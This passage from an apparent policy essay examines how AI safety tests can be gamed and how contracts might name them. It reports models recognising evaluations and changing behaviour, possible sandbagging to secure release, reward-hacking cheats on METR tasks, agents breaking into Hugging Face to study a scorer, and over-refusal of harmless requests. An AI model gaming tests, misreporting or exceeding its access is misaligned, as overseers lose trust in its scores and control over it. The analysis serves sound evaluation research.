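| Manipulation of large groups of people | Partly covered, as false information or incitement | Listed |
| Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image | Listed | Absent |
| Discrimination | Nine entries | Absent |
| Infringement of copyright, privacy or reputation | Listed | Absent, though another chapter of the Code covers copyright |
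| Dangerous health advice to one person | Listed | Absent |

A chatbot could meet the Chinese threshold without anyone testing whether it would evade human oversight. If a developer assessed a model only for the Code's four risks, the model might still routinely slander people or insult their religion.

The four risks are only a minimum, however. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a company must also look for other systemic risks that its model could cause. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives threats to public health, fundamental rights and democratic processes as examples. The Code could therefore cover widespread discrimination, but not a single insult.

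The Chinese list describes content that the authorities or injured parties could object to, while the Code concerns severe, large-scale harm. Other laws cover defamation, so it makes little sense to criticise the Code for leaving it out.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) reports that, besides its list of 31 entries, the Chinese committee published a separate framework in September 2025 that sorts AI risks by their source. It also lists the 12 risk categories that NIST uses for generative AI. These include both weapons and intellectual property, as well as environmental damage, which neither the Chinese list nor the Code's four risks mention. But NIST has no separate category for loss of control. Because these lists differ, a contract that required tests for "all recognised AI risks" would leave the parties to argue over which list applied.

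### Too few questions, or too easy

A standard can list a risk but barely test for it. Under the Chinese standard, a bank of 2,000 questions may contain only 20 about endangering someone's health, and a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. A model that gave dangerous answers to a quarter of such questions would still have about a 6 percent chance of answering all ten safely.

Questions can also become too easy as models improve. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They found that many tasks in these benchmarks are no longer informative. Recent progress has been mostly on difficult tasks, which are also the ones researchers think matter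 for real-world risk.

An average can hide this kind of progress. Suppose a biology test has 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones. An older model answers all the easy questions and one hard one, for a score of 91. A newer model answers all the easy questions and seven hard ones, for a score of 97. The total rises by only six points, but the success rate on the hard questions rises from 10 to 70 percent. A company comparing the two models under the Code would get a much clearer warning from the hard questions alone.

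### The model and the system around it

The Chinese qualified rate measures a model's direct output, and the 31 risks all describe content, so they would not cover an agent that deleted a company's files without comment. The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also applies to providers of models rather than systems, although it includes a principle of assessing risk in context. Similarly, Yu and colleagues found that 68 percent of safety benchmarks use isolated, single exchanges with a model.

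Emmerson and colleagues measured how much difference the setting makes. They had a language model write a mock workplace around each benchmark question, with standing instructions, documents and earlier messages, and then put the same request in that setting. They tested 18 models, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. Four of the results were:

| Model | Original questions | Mock workplace |
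|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 90.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 88.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 81.2 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 51.5 |

Eleven of the 18 models scored lower in the mock workplaces and seven scored higher, so a buyer can't estimate a model's workplace score by subtracting a few points from its original score. Under a contract with a threshold of 80 on the original questions, Qwen 3.7 Flash would pass and GPT-5.6 Sol would fail, though GPT-5.6 Sol did far better in the workplaces.

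Some of the difference may come from how the researchers built the scenarios. A reviewer judged that 4 of 32 sampled scenarios had lost the original harm and so tested something else. In the one scenario published in full, the model's standing instructions are to work without ethical constraints, which makes it more like an attack than ordinary office use. The researchers had asked for scenarios without rules of conduct. The models also only had to write answers, so the test would not have detected the payment to the fraudster.

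The danger a system poses depends on who uses it as well as on its tools. Yu and colleagues built a small demonstration benchmark of mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short of a "good" response 12.5 percent of the time. Yet the estimated potential harm was about 14 times greater for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT, and a test of the model can't measure how many teenagers will use it. The estimate depends on assumptions about how often teenagers ask for such advice, and the researchers didn't observe any actual harm.

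### Changes after the test

China's standard requires providers to have a procedure for assessing safety again after "important" updates to a model. The Standardization Administration of China doesn't define "important" in that clause, so a provider could make a long series of small changes without ever deciding that one was important enough. Nor does the clause cover a change of use. If the buyer moved its invoice assistant to a hospital ward, the model would be the same but a wrong number could kill someone. (A separate clause requires providers to demonstrate that using AI in each field is safe.)

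Yu and colleagues recommend keeping a record of exact versions. A buyer can use that record to check whether it has the system that was tested, but not whether the test score still holds in a new setting. Emmerson and colleagues also warn that a provider's safeguards can change after an evaluation. If a supplier loosened a filter around the assistant, the assistant could become more dangerous without any change in the model's version number.

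### DualChem and ambiguous requests

Some benchmarks are designed to cover dangers that earlier ones left out. In October 2026 the testing company Scale AI released DualChem, developed with the Commerce Department division that assesses new AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that earlier chemistry benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. DualChem has 600 questions whose answers have both good and bad uses. For example, a chemist might need a procedure to make a useful material, but somebody else could use it to make a dangerous one.

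Experts selected the questions for this held-out test, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 leading models. Their accuracy was generally about 50 percent, and the best model reached about 67 percent. The models often rated a question's danger differently from the experts. They usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for the question.

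Answering isn't necessarily a mistake, because many people who ask such questions have good reasons. More worryingly, Scale found no link between a model's willingness to answer and the balance of risk and benefit. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

DualChem covers only chemistry, and it uses questions rather than laboratory work. Scale also wants to know how much a model helps a novice, but accuracy is only indirect evidence of that. A direct test would compare novices who use the model with novices who don't. The score would be a poor definition of "safe" in any case, because accurate answers help poisoners as well as students. The questions are secret, so a buyer can't check which chemical dangers they leave out, and the published results come from Scale itself.

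Another chemistry benchmark, *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), has an index that penalises models for refusing everything as well as for answering everything. The index is the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the share of dangerous requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered. A hypothetical model that refused 90 percent of dangerous requests and answered 40 percent of harmless ones would score √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6, while one that refused everything would score zero.

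The index leaves out an important kind of failure, in which a model reveals useful chemistry before it refuses or before the provider's safety system cuts it off. The benchmark's designers report these partial disclosures separately and exclude them from the refusal rate. A rule that relied on the index alone would ignore them, even though a poisoner could use the information.

### When is a partial test enough?

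No test covers everything, so a legislature that waited for a complete one would never pass a law. Partial tests still catch the failures they cover, often cheaply and before anyone gets hurt. Officials who rely on judgement instead can also overlook dangers. A buyer should reject an assistant that gives poison recipes to anyone who asks, even if Test T doesn't cover payments.

This is a good argument for treating a failing score as proof that a system is unsafe, but a weaker one for treating a passing score as proof of safety, because a pass is evidence only about the failures the test covers. A partial test therefore suits a rule that makes passing necessary but not sufficient for safety, with other requirements covering what the test omits. The Chinese standard works roughly this way.

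Defining a system as safe *if* it passes a test needs more support. This is defensible when the product has a narrow job, the parties can list most of the ways it could do harm, and someone repeats the test when the model or its use changes. The dangers the test leaves out should also be minor or covered by another rule. An assistant that only sorts invoices for twelve accountants, with no access to payments or outside email, might meet those conditions.

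Passing a named test isn't enough to show that a general assistant with a mailbox and a bank account is safe. It also isn't enough for a model that might help someone build a weapon, because a test could easily miss the rare failures that matter most. For such systems, a buyer or regulator can use the score as evidence about the harms the test covers, but needs other evidence before calling the system safe.

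## What happens when the test becomes the target?

The arithmetic on 1,000 questions from Test T assumed that nobody had trained the assistant on the questions or reported only the best of several runs. A supplier paid for reaching 90 percent has a reason to do both. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually state it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

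A score can rise without any gain in safety in at least four ways, and a retest with new questions exposes some of them better than others:

| Why the score rises | Example with Test T | Score on new questions of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | The supplier tests 27 versions and submits the one with the best score | Falls back to the true rate |
| Training on the test | The assistant learns the right answers to Test T's own questions | Falls to the rate for unfamiliar questions |
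| A feature that only accompanies safety | The assistant learns to refuse requests that contain alarming words | Stays high if the new questions contain the same words |
| Different behaviour in tests | The assistant recognises a test and takes more care | Stays high as long as it recognises the test |

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted such failures into four types, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In the regressional type, the measure matches the goal imperfectly, so the best score partly reflects something else, in the simplest case luck. A coach who picked basketball players by height alone would not get the best ones. In the extremal type, a relationship that holds for ordinary scores no longer holds at very high ones. In the causal type, raising the measure doesn't raise the goal, because the two went together for some other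 reason. In the adversarial type, somebody manipulates the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds overfitting, in which training fits a model to particular examples instead of the general skill.

### The best of 27 versions

Suppose a supplier has 27 versions of an assistant, and Test T has 200 questions and a pass threshold of 90 percent. Each version's true rate of correct answers is 86 percent, so none should pass. On average, a version gets 172 answers right, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.86 × 0.14), or about 4.9 answers. It needs 180 to pass, and a single version has about a 6 percent chance of reaching that.

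The supplier tests all 27 and submits the one with the highest score. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 27 will score on average about two standard deviations above the mean, which is nearly 182 right answers, or about 91 percent.

| Versions tested | Expected best score | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 percent | 6 percent |
| 5 | 89 percent | 26 percent |
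| 10 | 90 percent | 45 percent |
| 27 | 91 percent | 80 percent |
| 50 | 91 percent | 95 percent |

The winner is no safer than the other 26. If the buyer tested it on 200 new questions, it would score 86 percent on average and fail the test about 94 times in 100.

Real versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so their errors are not independent and the supplier gains less by picking the best. If all 27 gave identical answers, the supplier would gain nothing. A longer test also reduces the gain. With 2,000 questions, the best of the 27 would score only about 87.5 percent.

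If the versions also differ in quality, picking the highest-scoring one does some good. Suppose their true rates vary around 86 percent with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is about as much variation as luck adds in a 200-question test. The winner would then score about 93 percent on average and have a true rate between 89 and 90. The supplier has found a better assistant, but the score overstates the improvement, and the winner's true rate is probably just below a threshold that its score clears easily.

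### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to Llama 4's release. A company could keep such results to itself and publish only the best one.

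To measure how much this helped, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A company that published only the higher score would have gained several places each time, even when the two models were identical.

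LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*:

- The margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise.
- By LMArena's own analysis, a company that tests 50 versions gains only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks towards zero as new users vote.
- Any company may test privately, under a policy that LMArena published in March 2024.
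- Private tests help companies find their best model, which is what a good benchmark should do.

LMArena is right that the two copies' scores don't differ significantly, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its best result benefits from noise. LMArena's argument about new votes is better, because a leaderboard that keeps collecting votes gradually corrects a lucky start, just as 200 new questions would correct a lucky score on Test T. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena also planned to mark its model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. A contract that requires a single passing result has no way to correct a lucky score.

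The size of the advantage is still uncertain. Singh and colleagues simulated it and give two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected that the result depends on how widely the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

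### Training on the questions

Memorising part of a test raises the score. Suppose an assistant gives harmless answers to 80 percent of unfamiliar questions, but learned the right answers to 60 percent of Test T's questions during training. It scores 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80, or 92 percent, and passes.

A developer can also raise a model's test score without having the exact questions. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data, but with different shares of conversations from Chatbot Arena, and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions in the same style. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 percent, the win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The benefits for other tasks were limited, so the model had mostly become better at this kind of test.

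LMArena replied that ArenaHard results prove nothing about the real leaderboard because ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues point out that results on the two are 98.6 percent correlated. But a correlation among existing models may not hold for a model trained on Arena data, which is the kind of breakdown Goodhart described.

If a developer follows the Chinese standard's suggestion to optimise a model on a bank of safety questions, the model might become safer in general or only on questions like those in the bank, and you can't tell which from the model's score on that bank.

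### Learning the wording of a test

Safety training can also become tuned to the wording of test questions. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that many other safety tests build on. The requests rely heavily on what the researchers call triggering cues, words with such obvious criminal or violent overtones that people with bad intentions would rarely use them.

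Over 45 percent of AdvBench's 520 requests are also near-copies of another request, and over 11 percent are almost exact copies. The test therefore contains far fewer than 520 independent questions. Test T has the same problem because it includes ten wordings of each scenario.

When Golchin and Wetter gave ten models requests with the same intent but without the cues, the average share of harmful answers rose from about 4 to 88 percent on AdvBench and from about 11 to 79 percent on HarmBench. The models, which included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, had apparently learned to refuse alarming language more than dangerous requests. The two usually appear together in the tests, so a model can score well by refusing either.

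The direction of this result is more certain than its size. An AI model graded the answers, and a reworded request may not be exactly as dangerous as the original. The researchers work for Labelbox, a company that sells training data and so benefits if existing data looks poor. Developers have released newer models since the study. But the finding is what one would expect from training on familiar tests. It also suggests that a model that reacts to alarming words may refuse harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. The Chinese standard's bank of questions that a model should answer would detect some of these refusals.

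The graders can have the same weakness. Developers use guard models to check whether a request or an answer is harmful, both in tests and in finished products. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that guard models partly judge an answer by whether it sounds like a refusal, whatever else it contains. All seven guard models in one comparison made this mistake, to different degrees.

The training data may explain this. In one dataset, no refusals of harmful requests were labelled "harmful", and in another only 114 (0.58 percent) were. Such data gives a guard model almost no training in spotting harmful content that accompanies a refusal. If the model under test and the grader both rely on the same refusal wording, the score could rise while the answers stay as dangerous as before.

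This is the causal type of Goodhart's law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so an automatic grader may learn to favour length. A developer who then trains a model to score well with the grader gets longer answers that are no better.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests, but a language model can acquire this ability in training without anyone intending it. The ability does no harm by itself, and a model that recognises a test may behave as it would have otherwise. Evidence that models recognise tests is therefore a weaker reason to doubt their results than evidence that they behave differently when they recognise one.

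In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a well-known figure on models' awareness of being tested. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces it to a stage in the training of OpenAI's o3 model that came before any safety training. The researchers gave the model tests of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. During that stage, the rate at which the model wrote in its reasoning that it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent, even though the stage included no training on alignment tests.

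The share of misaligned actions didn't follow the same pattern. One scenario tests whether a model that has filled in a private survey will falsify its answers when it has to give a copy to a safety board. The model reasoned more and more about who might be checking, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up close to where it had started. The released version of o3 sometimes remarked that a scenario looked like a test of alignment, and the researchers found that such reasoning did influence how often it misbehaved.

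Incentives also matter. In another scenario, OpenAI's researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation and that a high score would prevent its release. During training, the model began to reason about the evaluation much more often. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a low score would prevent release, there was no such increase. This is a problem for a test like Test U, because the model as well as its developer may have a reason to do badly.

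Further training can make test results harder to interpret. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent between this early stage and release, and reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. The model may have become honest, or it may have stopped writing down that it suspected a test. OpenAI was still working on ways to tell the difference. In the scenario where a high score blocks release, misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent, and reasoning about grading or oversight rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent.

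#### When a model misjudges what the test measures

Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) examines how AI agents react when they meet a warning or restriction during a long task. It compares six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations from real use. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

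All six models had lower success rates in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, which is the opposite of what the Volkswagen case would suggest. The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases. They also wrote this, falsely, in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases.

What a model thought the test was measuring made a large difference:

| What the model took the test to measure | Success rate |
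|---|---|
| Whether it respects warnings, which was correct | 61.3 percent |
| Whether it resists malicious instructions planted in its material | 22.8 percent |
| All attempts together | 46.1 percent |

A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen then tested whether these beliefs caused the difference. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its performance, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one moved performance substantially in opposite directions.

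These results suggest that awareness alone predicts behaviour poorly, and that a test can make a system look more dangerous than it is. They also show that a supplier could easily game a threshold by naming the test's objective in the assistant's standing instructions. This would probably raise the score without making the assistant any safer for users who never mention an objective. According to Infobae, the researchers acknowledged that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample. The study also covers only one kind of safety test, so it doesn't show that models do worse on tests in general.

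#### The newest models

Recent safety documents report more evaluation awareness but give less information about its effects. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card, which reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz considers this a regression because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. His worry is reasonable, but the scores would also be similar if the extra awareness made no difference.

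Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon also shows much more evaluation awareness, and finds mixed evidence on whether this affects the results. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says its models recognised tests in some scenarios and changed their behaviour, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic also thinks that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers can currently measure. It warns that a model could deliberately underperform to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring, though it presents this as a possibility and not as something its models routinely do.

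An experiment at Anthropic shows that the effect can be strong, at least in a model trained to have it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst graded tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model then cheated on other graded tasks. On ordinary requests it behaved as well as the normal version, refusing, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But it did things it otherwise refused to do when the researchers made it clear that a grader would score the result.

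Both this model and the six in Hsu and Arnesen's study behaved worse in certain tests than in ordinary use. When setting a pass mark, this error is less dangerous than the reverse, because it leads to rejecting a safe system rather than accepting a dangerous one. But neither result rules out that a model could behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

### Scoring a model that cheats

A model's score can depend on how the tester counts its behaviour, even when everybody agrees on what the model did. METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) ran its software tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses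 a strategy that the task forbids.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Under a rule that covered every model with a time horizon above 24 hours, the first method would exempt GPT-5.6 Sol and the other two would include it. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, which favours counting the attempt as a failure. But a failure understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly, and finding a hidden fault in a test also takes skill. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, although that method sounds neutral.

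METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors. METR also believes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so two testers who agreed on how to count cheating might still get different results.

METR found the model's open misconduct somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. On that view, a better honesty score could reflect better concealment, and evaluators could not tell from the score alone whether it did. METR had to let OpenAI review its text before publication, but reports that it did not change its conclusions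 as a result.

During a cyber evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face. METR reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### When aiming at the test improves safety

Developers need to measure safety in order to improve it. OpenAI wrote in *How we measure alignment* (2026), "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it." Most of what people learn for a driving test also makes them safer on the road. A supplier that works hard to pass a good version of Test T could likewise end up with a safer assistant.

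There is some evidence that this happens. OpenAI reports that after incidents with a model that works on tasks for long periods, it paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It says that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. OpenAI also changed its monitoring at the time, so it is hard to tell how much the tests contributed. But the result makes sense, because the tests were based on real failures rather than assumptions about what a dangerous request sounds like.

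The reply holds under four conditions:

1. The test resembles real use, including the length of the tasks.
2. Somebody confirms the improvement on questions that played no part in training the model or choosing between versions.
3. The model behaves in real use as it does in the test, which somebody has to check by looking at real use.
4. The test is rarely wrong by a wide margin.

The first condition is hard to meet even with real material. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* proposes starting from anonymised conversations with an earlier model and simulating how a new one would respond. This should give a more representative set of cases than invented questions. But Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI, a model can detect such simulations if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers, and that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models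 may look artificial to the next.

The last condition comes from the mathematics of Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* models a measure M as the sum of the goal G and an error ξ (M = G + ξ). If the errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are extremely rare and the law is weak. Choosing systems with higher scores still yields better systems, although the scores exaggerate the improvement, as they did with the 27 versions whose quality varied. If very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, the law is strong, and among the highest-scoring systems a higher score goes with a worse result.

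An invented example shows how this can happen. Out of 1,000 assistants, 990 have no trick for passing the test. Their true rates average 86 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and luck adds about as much variation to their scores. The other ten also have an average true rate of 86 percent, but they have learned to recognise Test T and always score 99.

| Threshold | Assistants that pass without the trick | Assistants that pass with it | Average true rate of those that pass |
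|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | About 128 | 10 | About 89 percent |
| 95 percent | About 5 | 10 | About 88 percent |
| 98 percent | Fewer than 1 | 10 | About 86 percent |

At a threshold of 90, the test works fairly well, because most of the assistants that pass are safer than average. Raising the threshold to 98 makes the test look stricter, but it removes nearly every assistant except the ten with the trick, so those that pass are no safer than the average untested assistant. A regulator could not tell this from the scores alone. It would have to compare how the assistants behave in use, where the ten would do no better than the rest.

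## How can a text name a test and still protect what the test is for?

Raising the threshold on Test T can favour assistants that recognise the test, so a drafter who wants to protect the buyer has to change other parts of the text, such as what the supplier promises besides a score, who runs the test, and what happens after a pass. Each remedy below costs money or reduces certainty. Most AI rules are too new to have a record, so much of the evidence for these remedies comes from cars, aircraft and medical products.

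### Promise a result as well as a score

A supplier that promises both a score on Test T and an outcome in use can't answer a complaint about the $40,000 payment by pointing to its 93 percent score. The second promise covers failures the test misses and reduces the reward for gaming it. The contract should also state which promise prevails. In the MT Højgaard case, two courts read the same contract in opposite ways before the UK Supreme Court gave priority to the stricter requirement. One sentence can prevent that dispute: "A pass on Test T does not reduce the supplier's other duties."

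The promised outcome should be one a court can check. A promise that the assistant "shall pay only suppliers on the buyer's approved list" leaves much less to prove than a promise that it "shall be safe". Drafters can write specific promises for the dangers they foresee and a general promise, such as "no unreasonable risk", for those they don't.

Suppliers will charge for the general promise. If a supplier expects the promise to lead to one $500,000 claim every 50 years, the promise costs $10,000 a year on average. If the supplier can't tell whether to expect a claim every 50 years or every ten, it may charge up to $50,000 a year or refuse to sign. A cap on liability lowers the price but leaves the buyer with part of the risk.

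Courts enforce promises both to meet a named test and to achieve the result it is for, but this is only weak evidence that the second promise prevents failures. The foundations at the Robin Rigg wind farm slipped despite the promise of a 20-year life, and the judgment only decided who paid for the repairs. The second promise might still help if a supplier that expects to pay for failures looks for dangers the test doesn't cover.

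### Refer to current good practice

A named test ages, so a text can require good testing without fixing the test. The EU's code of practice does this for the full risk assessment of the most capable models. It requires evaluations to have three qualities:

- **Internal validity** means that the result is correct for the test itself. Test T lacks it if the grader misses harmful answers, or if the assistant has memorised the questions.
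- **External validity** means that the result carries over to conditions outside the test. Test T lacks it if an assistant that handles provocative questions well makes dangerous mistakes with invoices.
- **Reproducibility** means that somebody who repeats the test in the same way gets a consistent result. That requires a record of the model version, the settings, the questions and the grader.

A test can have one of these qualities without the others. The laboratory emissions test that Volkswagen's cars passed was easy to reproduce, but its results were a poor guide to emissions on the road.

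The European Commission's text adds that appropriate measures will often have to match "at least the state of the art". A company may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code also recognises new methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. Another recital requires everyone to interpret the commitments in light of their objective of assessing and reducing systemic risks. This comes close to writing the broad reading into the text. A similar sentence in Virginia's law would have made it harder for the state to treat one-to-one face matching as "relevant" to searches of mug shots.

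The Code doesn't require the three qualities for the lighter checks that companies run while developing a model. These frequent checks are useful, but a company that relied on them as proof of safety would be claiming more for them than the Code does.

Requiring "state of the art" methods creates uncertainty, because a company can know that it scored 93 percent but not whether a regulator will agree that its methods met that standard. A private contract can reduce this uncertainty by naming a body, such as NIST, whose current guidance applies. The choice of words also matters, because common practice can be poor. Few of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so a contract that required "normal industry practice" might not require either.

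There is little evidence yet on whether this approach works. The Code dates from 2025, and no published decision appears to have depended on what these three terms mean.

### Keep the questions secret, or change them

New questions reveal when a model's score came from memorisation or luck. In 2024 Scale AI, the company behind DualChem's held-out chemistry questions, wrote over 1,000 new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public benchmark and tested leading models on both sets. Some model families scored several percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models scored about the same on both. A buyer who saw only the public scores could not have told which group a model was in.

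Keeping test questions secret helps less when a model has learned to refuse prompts that contain alarming words or to recognise tests. The questions also won't stay secret unless the contract forbids the supplier from keeping them or training on them, much as GSA's March draft did.

Fair notice is the main objection. A supplier that loses a contract over a secret test can't check whether the questions were reasonable or the grading correct. But a drafter can keep the questions secret while publishing almost everything else:

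- the subjects, and roughly how many questions cover each one
- the rules for grading an answer, with examples
- the threshold
- a practice set of the same difficulty
- a way to appeal, in which an independent expert looks at the disputed questions in confidence

The classified American benchmark's threshold is also secret. But AILuminate is closer to the arrangement above, because it has a practice test and a hidden official test.

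If an expert needs 20 minutes to write and check a question, replacing a set of 1,000 takes about 333 hours. The new edition may also be harder than the last. To check, testers can keep 200 secret questions from the old edition and run them alongside the new ones. If an assistant scores the same as before on the old questions but five points lower on the new ones, the new edition is probably harder.

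### Check behaviour in use

The EU added a road test to its approval procedure after the Volkswagen scandal. The test uses portable measuring equipment attached to the exhaust, and the route includes town, country and motorway driving. New types of car had to pass it from September 2017, and all new cars from 2019.

The limit for diesel cars under the Euro 6 standard was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that helped to expose Volkswagen, published on-road measurements of 15 modern diesel cars. On average they emitted about seven times that limit. The German Environment Agency's estimates, which draw on measurements of many models, allow a comparison over time:

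| Diesel cars | Average emissions on the road |
|---|---|
| Euro 6 cars from before the road test (2017 estimate) | About 500 mg/km |
| First cars approved with the road test (2019 estimate) | About 50 mg/km |

The laboratory limit stayed at 80 milligrams, so a stricter limit doesn't explain the drop of about 90 percent. The road test actually allowed more at first, 168 milligrams, partly because portable equipment is less precise. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, since manufacturers were under intense public pressure and exhaust treatment was getting better. But this is the best evidence for any of the remedies, because it is a before-and-after comparison of the outcome people cared about.

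The road test also has gaps. For example, it doesn't cover driving outside its permitted range of temperatures and altitudes. It is still easier to design than a check on an AI assistant, because every diesel engine emits nitrogen oxides whenever it runs, whereas serious harm from an assistant may be rare and take months to appear. A buyer who graded 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a month would quickly notice a fault that affects 2 percent of conversations, but would wait over eight years on average to see one that affects one in 100,000.

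Checks made while a system is in use can find problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed. It is sensible to start these checks with limited use before a wider release, because fewer people are exposed while the supplier is still learning how the system fails.

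Monitoring costs money too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's monitoring uses an extra 20 percent of computing power during development. For the invoice assistant, grading 1,000 conversations at three minutes each would take 50 hours a month, and the graders would see any private information in them.

### Require a safety case

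A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says the argument has to be defensible, which means that somebody should be able to challenge it. The paper dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and other safety-critical industries later adopted them.

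The argument starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. For an assistant that handles invoices and payments, the main claim might be that it is safe enough for the buyer's accounts department:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| It rarely writes harmful answers | It scored 93 percent on Test T | The supplier trained it on the questions |
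| It can't pay a fraudster | Separate software blocks payments to anyone who isn't on an approved list, and testers sent 2,000 false invoices without getting a payment | An employee adds a fraudster to the list |
| Somebody will notice a mistake quickly | An accountant reviews all payments every day | The accountant stops reading carefully after six months without a mistake |

Test T supports only the first of these claims, and the table shows that it has no bearing on payments. A safety case therefore addresses coverage gaps by requiring the supplier to explain why the evidence is enough. *Safety Cases Explained* adds that companies can choose how to argue for a claim and adapt the argument when the technology changes. They also benefit from developing better tests and safeguards, which make the case more convincing.

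The buyer or regulator still has to decide how much risk to accept. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough. It takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, which leaves open how much risk is unacceptable.

#### OpenAI's proposal

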